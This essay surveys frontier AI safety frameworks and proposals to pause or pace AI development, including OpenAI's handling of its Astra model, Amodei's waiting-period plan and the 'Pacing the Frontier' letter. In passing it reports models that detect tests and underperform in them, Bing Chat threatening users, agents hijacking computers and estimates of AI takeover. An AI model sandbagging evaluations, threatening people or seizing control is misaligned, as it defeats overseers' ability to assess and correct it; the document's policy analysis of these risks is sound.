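After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, documents that describe how they would manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have promised much more by adopting commitments that others had already made.

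Stelling and colleagues think a framework should contain if-then rules. When a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of the company's safeguards must reach a matching level, or the company pauses development or deployment until it does. Most companies promised less. They wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing, or would take them "as appropriate", and left unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

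Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which gives each company a reason to continue when another does. This could have the opposite effect to Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, in which one company's failed test stops the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk this way could weaken standards across the industry. They also found that some companies had already weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

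Such wording is hard to enforce even where the law refers to it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can consider one and decide against it without breaking its promise. But the scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may act more cautiously than its documents require.

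### OpenAI's use of its "critical" threshold

OpenAI had to apply its own framework in August 2026. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It treated serious doubt as a reason to act, before it had established that Astra had those abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place.

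OpenAI published more about its response on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was adding stronger monitoring throughout its development process. OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training, including part of the training for Astra. The company called this "pacing", but a stop that lasts until safeguards are ready is a conditional pause.

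On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, the first model to do so. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at the company, told reporters that Astra could find new weaknesses in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI decided to restrict access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

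OpenAI wanted to guard against criminals using Astra to attack computers, and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. The second danger could arise before release, so the company also needed safeguards during development.

This episode is good evidence that a conditional pause can happen. A leading company stopped some valuable training because of a test result while its competitors kept working. But it stopped only part of its work, and only 25 days passed between the first announcement and the plan for limited access. OpenAI also designed the test, chose what to stop and decided when its safeguards were good enough. It was rewriting its framework at the same time, because most of it dated from 2023 and models were reaching levels that its writers had only imagined. Under coordinated pausing with a shared auditor, someone outside the company would have run the tests, and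 OpenAI's competitors would have had to pause work on similar models.

### How pacing differs from a pause

A conditional pause has no effect until a model fails a test, whereas pacing limits the speed of development continuously. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position. Pacing would instead let society speed up development when people were comfortable with security and slow it down when institutions were struggling to keep up. However, Leicht complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. Opponents can therefore accuse supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters can claim benefits that no actual policy would bring.

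"Slower" is ambiguous, because it can mean slower than today's pace or slower than the pace AI would otherwise reach. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who signed the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, meant the second. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ball said the slowdown would be temporary, and to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". By this definition, AI could improve faster next year than this year and pacing could still be working as intended. An observer would have to estimate how fast progress would have been otherwise to tell whether it had slowed in Ball's sense, whereas they could tell that a training run had stopped without such an estimate.

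### Amodei's proposals of June, September and November 2026

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for progressively stronger measures in three essays in 2026. Before that, Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now clear enough for binding regulation. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers.

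Under the June plan, a qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, with protections against political favouritism. Amodei thought tougher measures might soon be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, but he did not want to adopt them yet.

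By September he was more worried. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His new plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
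- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The embedded evaluators in the first step would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. Anthropic committed to this step at once and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can find a problem, but somebody else has to make the company fix it.

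Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would supply some of that missing power. The law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the main provisions, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.

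| Essay | What the government could block | Who would check | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Deployment of models with unacceptable risks in four areas | Third-party testers | None yet |
| September | No new power in the three-step plan | Embedded evaluators | Limits agreed between companies in democracies |
| November | Training, internal use and release | Official or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next |

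The biggest change in the November plan is the power to block training. The June plan would have let a company keep using a dangerous model internally. Under the November plan, officials could order the company to stop building it, a conditional pause with legal force. Amodei would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports the power but expects the decisions to be contentious because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

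Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions from Amodei and agrees with both. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He thinks companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He also saw little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

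The argument about authoritarian states is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. But pacing would also reduce the American lead, though more slowly. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. One reason to agree, given in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If that advantage is large enough to allow a slowdown, it might also allow a short pause, so the argument about authoritarian states does not by itself show that every pause would be a mistake.

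A pause on training would delay only the benefits that depend on stronger models. Whether that delay is worth accepting depends largely on Amodei's third reason, that developers can build AI safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

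Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a very loose conditional pause, because it does not specify what evidence would change the company's mind or who outside the company could declare the condition met.

Scientific American reported that Anthropic itself has suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development. The company said the leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think this was a genuine call to slow down and suspected that Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

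Amodei also wants to stay at the frontier because he believes that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, competitors copy it to attract staff and customers, a process he calls a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's standards are far too low, because every company would then race towards superintelligence without being safe enough.

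### How much a waiting period would slow development

The most specific part of Amodei's plan is his speed limit. A company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He does not object to all AI assistance, since companies have been using AI for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter data.

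The effect of a wait depends on what the company may do during it. Suppose the company takes T days to develop each generation of models and must then wait d days before starting work on the next. Each generation now takes T + d days, so development proceeds at T/(T + d) of its former pace. If a generation takes 60 days to develop and the wait is 90 days, the pace falls to 60/150, or 40 per cent.

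| Time to develop a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 120 days | 90% | 67% | 57% |
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |

These percentages assume that all work on the next model stops during the wait. If researchers can build the next model at full speed while the finished one waits, the pace does not change. A 90-day wait can therefore more than halve the speed of progress or have no effect on it, depending on how legislators write the rule.

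Amodei's version falls between these extremes, because researchers could keep working with an older model. Suppose the older model lets them work at a fraction r of the speed they would reach with the new one. During a wait of d days, they complete work that would have taken rd days with the new model. If that is not enough to finish the next generation, which would take T days without a wait, the generation takes T + (1 − r)d days in total. With a development time of 120 days, a wait of 90 days and r = 0.8, each generation takes 138 days. The pace falls to 87 per cent of what it would be without a wait, compared with 57 per cent if all work had to stop during the wait.

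More elaborate models also give modest delays. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the rule applies to successive AI models, but it is still fairly short because the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the newest one.

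Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates roughly match Gould and Bostock's, but both come from the same underlying model, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland also assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, assumptions that favor the policy.

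In September Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals, as they stand, would not gain that much time. His plan allows for a longer wait, which might gain enough, but the initial wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter than the year or two he said could help.

Anthropic has begun with smaller measures. It adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Lifland's modelling suggests that the 14-day wait would matter more than the training delay, although the delay made the headline in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would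 delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. Putting off one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

A law would also have to specify when the waiting period begins. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days. This period would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90.

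Under annawang's rule, the company could keep training the model during the wait. Blocking training of the next checkpoint too would slow progress more, but annawang expected companies to respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing, and worried that better algorithms would accumulate unused and cause a jump later.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Patel thinks this would help developers find and correct alignment problems. It would also stop a company from using a secret model to get further ahead. But some models are dangerous because of what users could do with them. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking tools for that reason, and a rule requiring full release would conflict with such a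 restriction.

### The AI Futures Project's options and Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a broader set of options about a week after the July letter. *How to pace the US frontier* describes four policies that the American government could adopt without waiting for other countries.

| Policy | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
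| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, with results published | Most research advances both safety and capabilities |
| Limit on the models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Maximum level of risk | Less than a 1% existential risk each month | Assessors have to make subjective judgements |

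The project recommends starting with the simplest policy and moving towards the harder ones, choosing either the minimum shares or the limit on research models. The pause would be a stopgap until another policy was ready. The project therefore treats pausing and pacing as stages of one plan, whereas Amodei presents them as alternatives.

Minimum shares of computing power reserved for other uses would leave companies about 5 per cent for making models more capable. Requiring companies to publish their safety research would discourage them from passing off other work as safety research, since competitors would also benefit from it. Even so, the project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5 per cent of computing power to them would.

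The nine-month limit resembles Amodei's waiting period but is three to four and a half times as long. One attraction of the limit is that it would matter most if recursive self-improvement were very fast. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could accept it, because they would expect it to have little effect.

The project regards setting a maximum level of risk as the best policy in principle, because it would slow companies only when slowing made people safer. Its worked example supposes a 75 per cent chance that AI permanently takes control from humans if development continues at full speed. Regulation might reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project translates that into a limit of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three frontier companies. If each independently created that much risk every month, the total would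 reach 40 per cent after about 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

These numbers are illustrative, and the project says they are very uncertain. They still show why some advocates of pacing think action by one country is not enough. The project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so American rules alone could gain roughly that much time.

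The project's Plan A is an international agreement to pace AI, which it thinks could gain years or even decades. Under the plan, all AI research would become public, so that countries could check one another's work more easily and companies would gain less by racing. But the project warns that the agreement could create a large compute overhang, so AI could advance very quickly if it collapsed.

Later proposals from the group put more emphasis on computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes having auditors verify how each company divides its computing power, then capping the share used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. In their example of a company without a cap, the share is 64 per cent. They think a year would probably not be enough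 to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to establish a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's draft treaty.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a cap on compute for AI R&D to a rule that companies use only older models for research, but would ideally have both. The cap would slow progress immediately, while the rule would have more of its effect in the long term.

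The AI Futures Project's researchers disagreed in the summer about how soon to begin strict pacing. All of them wanted it once AI could do so much programming that companies would rather dismiss every human software engineer than give up the AI. Their median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought starting immediately would be clearly good, and others thought it would make little difference or help only slightly.

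By December, Lifland was arguing for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would use the time to seek an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The pause could therefore end because China chose to race, even if researchers still did not know how to build superintelligence safely.

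## The case for study and preparation while development continues

A slowdown would require tests that show when a model is dangerous, ways for rivals to check on one another, and a body with the authority to decide. Most of this does not exist yet. Many researchers and company leaders therefore want governments and developers to gather the evidence and build the tools first. Some expect to need a slowdown soon, and others hope never to need one. Both groups would let companies keep training stronger models in the meantime.

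### Why the evidence is slow to arrive

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described two partial solutions to the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers risk acting either too early or too late. Some companies and governments are developing early warning systems, which trigger safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. Others want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because only the second approach would make the developer wait.

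Tests of AI models often give inconclusive results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and in experiments some have performed worse in tests than elsewhere. Some faults appear only when models are in use. In one study, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

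Better science would leave other obstacles in place. Developers withhold much of what they know about training data and internal test results. Outsiders cannot repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Major laws take years to pass, while models improve from month to month. A programme of study therefore needs rules on disclosure and access as well as money for research.

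In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind accept that precautions against severe harm cannot wait for conclusive evidence. They plan to prepare now for some risks and defer others until they know more about the relevant capabilities. They expect to foresee the deferred risks in time, provided that safety research speeds up in parallel. Advocates of an immediate halt disagree because they think nobody can tell in advance how much training would produce a dangerous model.

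### Evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill aimed at future catastrophes, and said that regulation must be "based on empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both as examples of a growing coalition for "evidence-based AI policy". A moratorium on training would be about as committal as AI policy gets, so by Bommasani's standard it would need very good evidence.

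Supporters of this approach do not simply tell governments to wait. They want policy to speed up the production of evidence, through measures such as these:

- Outside evaluators help to test models before release, and publish the conditions under which they worked.
- Companies disclose their safety practices to the public as well as to governments.
- Somebody collects reports of harm after release, as governments already do for cyberattacks.
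- The law protects independent researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith, which many companies' terms of service forbid.

Supporters pay particular attention to marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. They also favour if-then rules, which require a response if a specified condition is met. People who disagree about the risks can still support such rules. The response could be a pause, which would make a conditional pause part of the programme of study, or something much milder.

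International groups of scientists have made similar requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, asks policymakers to set up "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

Many such programmes are weak because nobody can tell when they are complete. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues set four milestones, including a classification of AI risks and research on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues found these easy to agree with but "unworkably vague", and pointed out that existing reports arguably met them already. The 2023 open letter had a similar fault, since it called for a pause without a condition for resuming development. A study with no defined end could postpone a decision for just as long.

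### How a demand for evidence can cause delay

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often called for more research to avoid regulation. They print three unattributed statements and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. The statements, which are hard to tell apart, come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. The similarity is good evidence that calls for more research are open to misuse, but a sincere sceptic would use much the same words, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating the coalition as uniform.

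Their more important objection is that the existing evidence is biased. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on what had caused them, so other researchers could not learn from the incident. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. A good record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions made engineers more inclined to neglect warnings before it exploded in 1986.

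Casper and colleagues also object that the article by Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose five co-authors' ties to AI companies. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because requirements to register models, assess risks or report incidents produce the missing information.

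This makes their paper a poor argument for a pause. A limit on training runs is a substantive rule, so by their reasoning a lack of evidence counts somewhat against it. They object to leaving study voluntary, and they list 15 process rules that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks are real. In their February 2025 comparison, the European Union had fully adopted nine, China and South Korea three each, and the United States only one, a government institute to study AI. California has since passed a law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to judge the effects of such laws.

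Companies may object that 15 sets of paperwork would be a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. Some people also fear that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, and that informing such decisions is the purpose of evidence. This second reply is convincing about the effect of the information itself, but an agency set up to collect reports may also come to want more power.

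### Anthropic's evidence on recursive self-improvement

Some of the most detailed evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, which uses AI in this way. In May 2026, its *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (2026) listed AI-driven research as one of four subjects for the company's new in-house institute. On 4 June, the institute published its findings in *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which included figures Anthropic had not previously released.

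| What Anthropic measured | Earlier result | Later result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, spring 2026 | Lines of code measure quantity, so the true gain is almost certainly smaller |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 | A Claude model judged what counted as success |
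| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | People had fixed the goal in advance |
| How often the model chose a better next step than a researcher who had taken a wrong turn | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | About 20% where the researcher had chosen well |

In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of AI agents work on an open question in safety research, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two people closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

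These results support the claim that AI now carries out research tasks very quickly once somebody has defined them. They are weaker evidence that AI can decide which research is worth doing, and the institute itself regards this as the main remaining gap. It describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, or AI systems build their successors on their own. It thinks the second is the most likely on current evidence. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports an objection from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, that Anthropic had mostly shown faster programming tools under human supervision.

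### The option to pause

Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They wrote that companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another, and that somebody would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Anthropic did not answer these questions but promised to study them, hold discussions with governments and other companies, and publish the results. It expected to slow down or pause if such a system existed and the other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

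Many readers took this as a request to stop. The Fudan University analysis calls it a "pause initiative" and contrasts it with the company's conduct. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before the statement, and it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after the statement. Marcus thought the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", as reported in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The share sale gave Anthropic a commercial reason to advertise its caution and its technical lead. Releasing the new models does not show that Anthropic broke its word, though, because it had offered to slow down only if others did.

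A different objection is that the research could succeed without making a pause possible. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) accepts that studying verification might help, but argues that governments that kept to an agreement could not enforce it on a large and powerful country that did not. If so, better detection would reveal violations they could not stop. That would still be of some use, because they could end their own pause before falling far behind.

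### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an institution that could start with testing and handle a slowdown later. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), he argued that the United States should set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that independent experts would hold a majority on the board and that the body could ideally begin work before the end of the year.

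The scheme would develop in stages:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, or standard tests, and updates them regularly. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class".
2. Companies voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests have proved effective, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
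4. If the risks become serious enough, the body tightens the rules, and could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies "if deemed necessary".

Benchmark scores, like the traits listed in Sanders's bill, depend on what a finished model can do, so they have the same advantages and drawbacks. The thresholds also exempt start-ups and universities with weaker models.

Hassabis wrote that the review would last "up to 30 days", but *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as at least 30 days. Even in its compulsory form, the review would restrict only deployment, not training or internal use, so the body would need further powers and much more information before it could coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis did not specify who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or whether a company could refuse.

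An episode in June strengthened the argument for having an institution ready. The American government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, Axios reported. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". It suggests that a government without a prepared process may still intervene, but more abruptly and less predictably.

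The proposal won support from people who agree on little else. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes AI regulation, saw merit in it. Critics doubted that an industry could police itself. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy counted at least 13 that qualified. Yoshua Bengio understood the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Hassabis's condition that the tests prove effective and robust does not specify who would judge them or by when.

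### *Pacing the Frontier*, clause by clause

Two weeks later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The text is a few sentences long, and its wording matters because many people later argued about what the signatories had asked for.

They write that AI could make the future dramatically better, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and there is "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control. This warning includes no date or probability.

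The signatories also write that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise AI more closely. A person can accept this and still believe that a slowdown will probably never be necessary. The signatories add that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

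The signatories end by asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing "automated AI development". Because they ask the government to support the effort, other countries and organisations could lead parts of it. The tools are meant for pacing the automation of AI research rather than AI in general.

This request would not require anyone to stop or slow anything. The signatories make no promises on behalf of their employers and set no deadline, capability threshold or trigger for using the tools. The government could grant the request by paying for research and hosting negotiations while every company trained its next model. The statement is therefore a call for study and preparation, although some critics read it as a disguised call for a pause. Dario Amodei, who signed it, went further in September and called for companies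 to slow down.

### Who signed, and why

The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and later reached 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. Meta was visibly divided, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained the same day that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

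Support was widespread at the top but limited overall. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a count that compares early signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures, 28 July | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

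These staff numbers are rough and include many people who do not work on AI models. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been too busy, or never seen the statement. The count therefore shows that many senior people support preparation, but not what most staff think.

Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, did not know "whether or when" AI development would need to slow down, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind similarly wrote that coordinating a change of pace may be needed and would be hard and take preparation, so making sure the option exists is "obviously good".

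Other signatories held quite different views on slowing or stopping AI development. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed any stop and promised to fight a permanent pause. Sutskever warned in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. The statement's wording let all of them sign without agreeing on how fast AI should advance. According to Mowshowitz, most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as the statement's opponents want it to, and want to avoid only an extreme acceleration beyond that.

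Some opponents suspected the signatories of trying to keep out competitors or exaggerate the power of their products. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He can vouch only for people he knows, but the motives of chief executives matter less here than they would for a licensing law, because research into verification does not by itself exclude anyone from the market.

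### What preparation has to achieve

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this kind of preparation as "building the brakes". People with very different forecasts can support it because it is worthwhile whenever its cost is less than p × r × B, where p is the chance that the world will need a slowdown, r is the chance that the tools will be ready and work if it does, and B is the benefit of having them. If p is 10 per cent and r is 30 per cent, preparation is worthwhile at a cost of up to 3 per cent of B, which is a large amount if B includes avoiding a catastrophe.

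This explains how Ball could sign without predicting that a slowdown would be necessary. Most of the disagreement is about r. The Internet Governance Project thinks r is very low because nobody could enforce an agreement on a large state. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is a year away may also consider r low because the tools would arrive too late, and would rather stop first and build them during the pause. Preparing costs money, and governments might also misuse the tools or treat preparing as a substitute for acting.

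The statement does not describe the tools, so it is little help in estimating r. Tim Fist, whom Mowshowitz cites, noticed this gap and suggested starting with better government monitoring, more transparency from companies and stricter enforcement of chip export controls. Mowshowitz agreed but thought diplomacy should start at the same time, because negotiations are slow. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with disclosure about training and internal use of models, arguing that voters and legislators cannot decide on a pace they know nothing about. These measures would be useful even if nobody ever slowed AI development.

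### Soares's complaint that the statement is too soft

Nate Soares of MIRI, the organisation behind the draft treaty for a worldwide halt, was glad the statement existed but thought it far too mild. He went through it phrase by phrase, and Mowshowitz replied to each criticism.

| Wording | Soares's criticism | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A better future is "not guaranteed" | Experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90% | Agrees that this is the weakest sentence |
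| "To realize AI's potential" | Assumes that AI is good and needs only a little extra care | Too harsh, though "potential upside" would have been better |
| "Emerging risks" | Could mean today's faults or the replacement of humanity | The ambiguity is deliberate and right |
| "Security measures" and "oversight" | Neither would restrain a superintelligence | Both are necessary, even if they are not enough |
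| "Pace" | Avoids the word "stop" | A good choice, because it separates pacing from a pause |

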